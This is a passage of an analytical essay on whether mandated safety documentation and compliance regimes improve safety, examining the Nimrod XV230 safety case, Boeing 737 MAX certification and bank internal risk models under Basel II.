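A duct carrying hot air ran through a dry bay, a compartment near the aircraft's fuel tanks. Fuel got into the compartment, most likely because a tank overflowed during refuelling, and the duct ignited it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the crew could not reach the fire and that the compartment had no fire protection. The danger had built up over two decades. The manufacturers fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made mid-air refuelling permanent in about 1989.

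The Nimrod had a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, so that somebody would find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

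According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation that somebody do further work. It left Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

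The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, then rated H73 "Tolerable". Air Commodore George Baber, who led the team, told the coroner's inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and admitted that it should have been graded higher, according to a press report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. QinetiQ also signed off BAE Systems' work, without reading any of BAE's reports.

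Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed individuals by name, but also a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to a box-ticking exercise. In his account, cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, including a target to reduce costs by 20% in five years, had distracted people from airworthiness. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

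It is unclear whether the safety case made the Nimrod more dangerous or only failed to make it safer. Haddon-Cave wrote of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety", and "at the expense of" suggests crowding out. Human Factors 101 likewise argues that the safety case created false security and diverted resources from managing safety. But Haddon-Cave mainly considers what would have happened with a good safety case, not what would have happened with none, which is the comparison needed here. The design flaws had already gone unnoticed for decades before the Nimrod had a safety case.

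The best argument that paperwork crowded out safety work comes from November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. Perhaps engineers would have responded more urgently if a recent hazard assessment had not rated the danger as improbable. This is speculation, though, and budget cuts or 30 years of safe flying could equally explain the lack of urgency.

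Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and having the military write them in-house. He also recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) reports that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up a new regulator in April 2010, but rejected the new name.

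### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The name "safety case" matters if people tend to find what they set out to prove. Nancy Leveson, a system-safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that an engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She proposed that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

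The bias can also spread to the official who reviews the argument. In the thread *NYTimes* (2014) on a system-safety mailing list, Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from the same bias. Another of Rae and Alexander's cases, the Boeing 787's batteries, suggests that they sometimes do.

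The fullest reply to Leveson came from Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated North Sea oil and gas for ten years at Britain's Health and Safety Executive and had helped develop its safety-case regime. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much weight on challenging what companies submit. He considers Nimrod a "seriously flawed" example on which to judge the method. He also cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how offshore companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had first thought about their operations in a structured way when writing a safety case.

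That last finding describes paperwork that teaches engineers something, which would make k negative in the earlier model. But the Vectra review dealt with perceived benefits, so it is weak evidence about accidents. Leveson's evidence is no better, because Wilkinson could find no source for her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. The British figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

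Wilkinson is right that the Nimrod safety case was badly done, but this defends safety cases as a method more than it defends a rule that requires them. If a regulator makes safety cases compulsory, firms will write some of them under budget pressure and for a customer who won't read them. If we blame every failure on bad execution, no accident could count against the rule. We would need to know how often safety cases turn out like the Nimrod's, and whether a regulator that challenges them makes that rare.

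In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, even though they work on them at the University of York. They consider confirmation bias a credible objection to the method. They also think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect, since they at least cost money that would probably have gone to some other safety activity. The displacement model depends on this diversion of money, but the diversion alone doesn't show whether the other activity would have done more good.

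### Telling productive paperwork from the other kind

An outsider can learn a lot by reading the safety documents. A careful reader of BAE Systems' reports on the Nimrod could have seen that many of the hazards were still open. An inspector should then ask what the document changed. A useful hazard analysis will usually have caused some expense or embarrassment, such as a redesigned part or a delayed launch. If years of analysis have never delayed anything, either the system was excellent from the start or the analysts did not look hard enough for hazards.

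Test records also deserve suspicion, because Rae and Alexander found teams that repeated a failed test until it passed or decided afterwards what counted as a pass. An outsider can check for both by asking for the pass criteria, the date they were written, and the results of every attempt. A more demanding check would be to plant a known fault in a design or draft safety case and see whether the reviewers catch it. This helps because effective and ineffective reviews look the same when there is no fault to find.

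It also helps to ask the people who do the work. *What is safety clutter?* proposes judging an activity by its contribution to safety, people's confidence in that contribution and whether they agree about it. An engineer who can name a fault that a form once caught gives better evidence for keeping the form than a manager who says the auditors expect it. Workers can be wrong about this, especially when a precaution guards against something none of them has seen.

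These checks can separate useful documents from useless ones, but detecting crowding out requires data from before the rule. If the regulator had recorded how many hours engineers spent examining equipment and following up odd readings in the year before a new requirement, it could see whether those hours fell afterwards and compare the change with that at firms the requirement did not cover.

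## What does the certification of aircraft show?

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, the manufacturer must show that the design meets hundreds of detailed safety requirements. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether it does, but relies on the manufacturer's own employees for much of the work. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Airliners certified this way nevertheless have an excellent safety record, so both critics and defenders of rules that require documented compliance can cite aviation.

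### Why Boeing's own engineers act for the regulator

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private parties, mainly because a manufacturer's engineers usually understand a new design best. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit inside the company acts on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, for example, an engineer paid by the company may decide whether a Boeing test report satisfies an FAA rule. Cost is another reason to delegate. In March 2019, Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

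The most detailed technical account of how this worked for the MAX is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and handed over more as the work went on.

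The reviewers thought delegation, which most aviation authorities practise, could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved, but they found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA. An engineer with a difficult question had to try to settle it inside the unit before involving the agency's experts. The engineer also had to give the unit a summary of any permitted technical conversation with the FAA.

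### How MCAS passed

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When the nose pointed too far above the direction of travel, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS measured this angle with only one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

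Engineers classify a possible failure by how bad it would be, and the worse it is, the rarer it has to be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in extreme manoeuvres, one step below "catastrophic". A hazardous failure may occur at most about once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing counted the malfunction as hazardous only when the aircraft was in an unusual part of its flight range, and put the chance of that at one in 1,000. Under this method, a malfunction once in 10,000 hours would have been rare enough:

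10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a misuse of the one-in-1,000 figure, which in its view was meant for choosing flight tests.

Boeing also relied on pilots to stop a malfunction, assuming they would recognise it in one second and react in another three. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct.

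The times came from FAA flight-test guidance, under which test pilots were to wait three seconds after recognising a fault before responding. Unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer delays, even when the pilots expected the event. The reviewers found no research supporting the three-second figure, which dated back to at least 1968. Under the guidance, manufacturers also had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so Boeing could use the standard figure without testing it.

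During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably at low speeds close to a stall. It extended MCAS to these conditions and made the system much more powerful.

| | MCAS as first designed | MCAS after the change |
|---|---|---|
| When it operated | Tight turns at high speed | Also at low speed, near a stall |
| What triggered it | A high nose angle and a strong acceleration | At low speed, a high nose angle alone |
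| Largest movement in one activation | About 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to reach this limit at 0.27 degrees per second | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |

Under the original limit, the software would have stopped by itself in about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to react. The change made a slow reaction much more dangerous. One faulty sensor could now also set off MCAS during an ordinary climb after take-off, and the software could activate again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing reasoned that several activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would undo each of them.

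Boeing did not redo its safety assessment when it added a low-speed function to the MCAS software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had assessed Revision C of the software requirements, but the low-speed function was added in Revision D and the aircraft was certified with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need for a new analysis. In both crashes, a false sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

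### Which failures were failures of compliance-based regulation?

Boeing met some of the requirements that should have prevented this. Legally, the MAX was an amended version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and any parts those changes affected. The angle sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not require Boeing to reassess them, even though they affected MCAS. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) also found that they had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft models. Together with the four-second assumption, this gap is a real failure of compliance-based regulation, because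 an honest manufacturer could have made the same mistakes.

MCAS also existed partly because of a rule. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the MAX without it risked failing a requirement about handling in high-speed turns. In a limited simulator session with the software switched off, the review team saw nothing unsafe in those turns. One could therefore argue that a handling rule made the MAX more dangerous, which would be crowding out in the strict sense. But the low-speed version of MCAS caused most of the harm, and Boeing added that version after finding unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The team wanted the FAA to check whether the aircraft was unsafe near a stall without help from software. If it was, the rule addressed a real danger and Boeing chose a bad way to deal with it.

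Boeing seems to have evaded other requirements. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's majority staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites minutes of a June 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, and the company planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. This resembles Coglianese and Lazer's firm that avoids studying its own hazards, because Boeing had a reason to present a new danger as something familiar.

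The label mattered, since the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought FAA staff would probably have demanded a special analysis of MCAS if they had understood it. Some Boeing engineers may sincerely have believed MCAS was familiar, because a military tanker already used a version of it, though that version differed in important ways.

Boeing also delivered most MAX aircraft with a warning light that did not work. The light was part of the approved design and should have told pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017 but did not tell the FAA until after the first crash. The company may also have interfered with testing while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

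The most serious problem was that Boeing withheld information from the FAA. It did not submit certification documents describing the increase in MCAS's power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the FAA. At Boeing's request, information about MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided on training could not judge whether pilots needed training on MCAS. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

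The FAA's flight-test staff did know about the change, but its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to Courthouse News. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found descriptions of MCAS scattered across several documents, many of them revised from papers for the previous 737. Boeing could therefore submit a great deal of paperwork without anyone at the FAA understanding the system.

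The MAX supports the criticism that a manufacturer can document its compliance with rules without making its product safe. Some Boeing engineers described their work to the reviewers as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons for them. But this doesn't show that Boeing would have been more careful with no certification. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, which supports stricter regulation. The later redesign dealt with hazards that a proper assessment could have caught, including the single sensor, the repeated commands and the software's power over the stabiliser (FAA, 2022).

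### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX as it climbed through about 14,830 feet near Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents. The NTSB found that workers had removed four bolts from the panel during a factory repair and that nobody had put them back, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

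Boeing required specialised technicians to open or close these panels, but none of them was at work when the crew closed this one. Nobody had filled out the required record of the removal either, so no quality inspector knew to check the panel, as NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains.

The door panel accident is poor evidence that compliance itself makes aircraft less safe. Boeing broke its own procedure, and following it would probably have prevented the accident. This differs from the sensor rule on the MAX, which Boeing obeyed. The procedure still had a weakness, because an inspection that starts only when somebody files a form is easy to miss.

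After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing production of the MAX. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits and that the auditors had recorded 97 alleged violations. Many of Boeing's failures involved workers not following an approved process. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, failed 7 of its 13 audits. Auditors there saw mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal. These numbers don't measure the risk of a crash. Without comparable audits from before the accident, we can't tell whether production had become worse or the FAA had started looking harder.

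The NTSB blamed the FAA as well as Boeing, because the FAA's routine inspections and audits had been ineffective. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the problems should have been evident to both, according to CBS News.

A panel of outside experts published its findings on Boeing's safety culture less than two months after the blowout. Congress had ordered the study in 2020 in response to the MAX crashes. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and, according to The Air Current, also conducted seven surveys and reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. By then Boeing had introduced a formal safety management system, but the experts did not find evidence that the company was as committed to safety as it said. Koenig (2024) reported that they saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and that constantly changing safety procedures confused employees. Some of the people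 who checked aircraft doubted that they could raise a problem without retaliation.

This is good evidence of decoupling, because a new safety system existed on paper while many employees did not understand or trust it. It is weaker evidence that the system took effort away from real safety work, since the panel could not observe Boeing without the system. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

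The FAA has since returned some of Boeing's authority. Besides approving a design, a regulator has to certify each finished aircraft before it can fly, and the FAA had stopped letting Boeing do this for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some MAXs and 787s in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the agency found comparable production quality in the weeks when it issued the certificates and the weeks when Boeing did, and on July 20, 2026, it let Boeing resume certifying all MAXs and 787s, according to the FAA (2026).

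Comparing alternating weeks is sensible because the same factories built the aircraft under similar conditions. But the comparison cannot show how Boeing will behave once the FAA no longer certifies every other week's aircraft. It also covered only the final check on finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a design flaw.

### What explains the safety record?

Flying on an airliner has become much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that airline accidents and attacks killed about one passenger per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019, American airlines had had only one passenger death in more than ten years. That run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided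 over Washington, killing 67 people.

A defender of certification can reasonably say that such a record would be very surprising if the paperwork were mostly useless, but certification is only one possible cause. Airlines all over the world fly the same certified Boeing and Airbus models, yet Barnett and a colleague found that the death risk per boarding in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times that in the safest. Design approval cannot explain this difference. Pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and the quality of national oversight are more likely causes. Design rules may still explain part of the improvement over time, since newer generations of airliners have crashed less often than older ones.

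Accident investigation and incident reporting probably explain part of it too. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

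Partly because of this accident, the FAA established the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. People who want to require AI developers to report incidents often cite the system as a model.

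In practice, Boeing's certification engineers had much less protection than these pilots. If they contacted the FAA about a problem, Boeing would hear about the conversation. A confidential channel might have helped with MCAS, because somebody at Boeing knew about the 10-second simulator test, but nobody can say whether that person would have used it.

The effect of incident reporting on safety is difficult to measure. Accident rates were already falling before 1976, and reports are voluntary, so a rise in their number may reflect more danger or more trust. Private flying offers a rough comparison. Private pilots can use the same reporting system, and the NTSB investigates their fatal accidents, but the rules for their aircraft and training are much looser. They have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, a far higher rate than the airlines'. Less experienced pilots and smaller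 aircraft explain much of this gap, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules, but it does suggest that reporting and investigation are not enough by themselves.

Market pressure is the remaining explanation, since nobody wants to board an unsafe aircraft. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied fatal airline accidents from 1960 to 1985 and found that the airline's shares lost only about 1% of their value on average. The MAX crashes cost Boeing far more, around $20 billion, but this did not prevent the mistakes that led to the door accident.

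Customers can also give a manufacturer reasons to compromise safety. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to keep MCAS from looking new. But competition does not seem to have ruined safety in general, since the accident rate kept falling after the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978.

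The evidence does not show exactly how much credit each of these institutions deserves, partly because they depend on one another. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Investigators had identified a danger, and the rule forced every airline to address it, including those that would not otherwise have done so. Many aviation requirements have a similar origin, which probably explains why complying with them usually makes aircraft safer.

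This also explains why the rules work less well for something new. No earlier airliner had crashed because of software like MCAS, so the rules contained little that was specific to it. Investigation then failed to produce a remedy quickly enough. Nine days after the first MAX crash, the FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure. It let the aircraft keep flying, even after its own analysis the following month estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The second crash came three months after that analysis. In 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating safety findings about critical new design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

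## What does bank regulation show?

Large banks, like Boeing, do much of the analysis that their regulators rely on. Under international rules introduced in 2007, a bank can use its own models to estimate how risky its loans are, and those estimates determine how much of its shareholders' money it has to put at risk. Researchers can check the estimates against actual defaults, which are far more common than plane crashes, and against one another, because several banks often lend to the same company.

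### Why a low risk estimate is worth money

A bank funds its loans with deposits, other borrowing, and capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. When loans go bad, the shareholders lose first. But governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so shareholders can keep the profits from risky lending and leave some of the losses to others. To reduce this moral hazard, regulators require a minimum amount of capital, and more for riskier assets.

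Each asset has a risk weight. With an 8% requirement,

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

A bank with €100 million of loans therefore needs €4 million of capital if the risk weight is 50%, but only €3.2 million if it is 40%. At 40%, it could instead keep the €4 million and lend €125 million. Banks generally regard capital as more expensive than deposits, so they have a financial reason to prefer the lower weight. But if the loans are as risky as before, the bank has become more fragile, because a loss of €3.5 million would wipe out €3.2 million of capital but not €4 million.

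Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, regulators set the risk weights, and nearly all company loans had a weight of 100%. A bank could therefore earn more by lending to a riskier company without holding more capital. Basel II tried to fix this by letting banks estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, which a formula converted into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve each model used for these estimates, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

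### Did banks understate their risk?

The best evidence comes from Germany, where banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted internal models. During the transition, a company might borrow from two of these banks, with one loan under the new system and the other still under the old one. Both banks had to report the probability that the company would default, which shouldn't depend on who was lending. But the estimate affected the capital requirement only for the loan under the new system.

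For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital. Under the new rule, defaults exceeded the banks' estimates in all five years, while the same banks' estimates for loans under the old rule were about right or slightly too high.

The error was largest for the supposedly safest borrowers, where the formula is steepest and a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital:

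| Reported chance of default within a year | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the average estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required if the bank had reported the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Altogether, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. That may exaggerate the usual gap, because the period included a recession. But a recession can't explain why two banks gave different estimates for the same company.

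Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. The errors were concentrated in new loans. Banks didn't significantly reduce their estimates for existing loans when these moved to the new rule, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. For a new loan, a loan officer may know that the borrower has weak managers, and leaving this out lowers the estimate without any change to the approved model. The multitask model predicts something close to this for information that a regulator can't verify.

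Banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rule, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. (Behn and colleagues could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample.) Risk estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital, even for the same company. Both findings are evidence against a more innocent explanation, that when banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may win, so estimates for new loans tend to be too low even if no bank is trying to save capital.

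The study provides strong evidence that banks understated risk, but weaker evidence that they made riskier loans. In a draft from January 2015, Behn and colleagues claimed that the reform had increased the credit risk of financial institutions. In the 2021 version, they claimed more cautiously that it had reduced banks' ability to absorb shocks, which fits the data better. Loans under the new rule defaulted somewhat more often, but banks had moved some kinds of loans to that rule before others. Banks that adopted internal models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, mostly to companies they rated as safe. So they were lending more with less capital, but the borrowers weren't clearly worse.

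American data support the same conclusion. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared what 15 banks reported between 2010 and 2013 about 14,870 syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default than other banks sharing the same loan. The difference could be as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%. It was greater for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. At banks with little capital, the reported risk was also a poorer guide to the interest rate the bank charged.

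This study can show only understated risk, because all the banks in each comparison held the same loan. Its results also need more caution than the German ones. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their capital. Banks can also honestly disagree about a loan's risk. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues traced disagreement over shared loans partly to differences in credit models and private information. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks found that their default estimates differed widely, but that only a few banks were consistently above or below the median.

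The two main studies also disagree about where the bias is greatest. The German study found it was greatest among the safest borrowers, whereas Plosser and Santos found a stronger effect for riskier ones. Both studies attribute their result to the shape of the Basel formula. They measured the bias differently, so the results may not contradict each other, but each is weaker evidence for an explanation that also fits the opposite result.

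Banks also estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. They report a figure called value-at-risk, typically the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often losses exceeded this figure at 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 such days, called exceptions, per quarter. The average was 0.54, close to that rate, because the banks overestimated their risk in the calm years of 2002–06, when there were only 0.09 exceptions per quarter, and greatly underestimated it during the financial crisis of 2007–09, when there were 1.52.

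Because a crisis could cause exceptions even at an honest bank, Begley and colleagues compared banks in the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. They also compared banks on either side of a penalty threshold. A bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Banks just above this threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. They argue that a bank above the threshold has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less to lose by understating its risk again. Bad models could also explain part of the difference, since a bank with a bad model is more likely to cross the threshold and may still be using that model afterwards. Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger sample.

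Again, this is evidence about reporting. A bank that doubles its bets and also doubles its reported value-at-risk should still have one exception in 100 days, so exception counts are weak evidence of whether banks with less capital took more risk.

### Did the rule make banks less safe?

The German study comes closest to showing crowding out, but it compares a complicated capital rule with a simpler one and doesn't estimate R₀, the risk with no capital rule. Even with the understated estimates, the new rule required about €46 billion of capital against the unsecured part of these loans. Banks that work this hard to reduce a requirement would presumably hold less capital without one.

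There is fairly good evidence that the new rule did harm compared with the old one. The average risk weight was 61.6% for loans under the old rule and 49.0% under the new one. Regulators had intended the new rule to be slightly more generous, but that explains little of the gap, because applying the new formula to the old loans gives an average of 59.0%. Some of the rest reflects differences between the loans. But when another bank lent to the same company in the same year, the weight under the new rule was still about 6.5 percentage points lower than the formula would have given with that bank's estimate. If actual capital fell with the requirement, the banks became more likely to fail. But some banks may have held more than the minimum, and the study doesn't account for the benefits of the extra lending.

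The banks' own understanding of risk seems to have suffered less than their reports did. They charged higher interest on loans that they reported as safer, which suggests that they didn't believe the reports. This resembles decoupling, but it was harmful because the reported number determined how large a loss the bank could survive.

### A published test that went out of date

Behn and colleagues doubt that having the regulator write the model would be enough, since banks would still adapt to it. American regulators had already tried this with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee home mortgages. From 2002 to 2008, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to set a capital requirement. A stress test calculates whether a company would survive an imagined disaster, in this case a long period of heavy mortgage losses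 and large changes in interest rates.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were passing their regulator's capital tests in early 2008. The US government took control of both companies that September and eventually spent about $190 billion rescuing them.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined how the test treated 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, even though mortgage lending was changing quickly. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Either mistake would have led it to underestimate losses.

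An earlier draft, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), described the test as "complex and fully disclosed". Disclosure could have increased risk-taking, because a company that can read the whole test can look for loans whose risk the test underestimates. But the test used an outdated model and a mild scenario, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have passed even if neither had looked for such loans. The case is therefore good evidence that complying with the test proved little about a company's safety, but not that the test caused more risk-taking.

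James McAndrews, research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thought the study had lessons for modern bank stress tests (Roland, 2015, *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds*). The Federal Reserve changes its scenarios every year and has kept many details of its models confidential, partly so that banks can't tailor their portfolios to them. In October 2025 it proposed publishing the models. This would make the tests easier to game, but it would also let outsiders point out when a model is out of date. OFHEO's model was public and still went years without an update, so publication alone doesn't ensure that a model is kept up to date.

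### Simple rules and the frisbee

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, argued that regulators should rely much more on simple rules. They say a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. A banking crisis is too complicated to calculate precisely. A model with thousands of parameters can fit the past very well and still predict badly, because it has fitted chance patterns in the data that won't recur.

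The main simple rule in this debate is the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets without weighting those assets by risk. In Haldane and Madouros's tests, simple measures like this one outperformed more complex ones, according to a summary by the Investment Office. Among about 100 of the world's largest banks, the leverage ratio at the end of 2006 predicted which would fail better than the risk-weighted ratio did. Haldane and Madouros also worried that detailed rules lead people to focus on satisfying the rules.

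Kwak (2012) described the disagreement as mostly "a shouting match over broad principles". One side thought simple limits were easier to monitor and harder to game, while the other thought a complicated world needed complicated rules. By then, the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, had generated more than 8,000 pages of rules.

The evidence from 2006 has an important weakness. Many of the banks, including most of those in Europe, did not face a leverage requirement at the time, so they were managing their risk-weighted ratios and had much less reason to manipulate the leverage ratio. Goodhart's law implies that a leverage ratio may predict failure less well once regulators enforce it.

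Simple rules are also easy to game in some ways. Basel I was simple, and it gave banks a reason to choose the riskiest loans within each category. A leverage requirement has only one category, so the incentive is stronger. Firms can also shrink their balance sheets for a day. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers used a transaction known as Repo 105 to move about $50 billion of assets off its books temporarily at the end of a quarter, so that its published leverage looked lower.

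A rule can still make banks safer overall when they game it. Grill, Lang and Smith (2015) studied European banks and found that a leverage requirement encouraged those with little capital to hold slightly riskier assets. But the extra capital more than offset this risk, so the banks became less likely to get into serious trouble, which is the opposite of crowding out.

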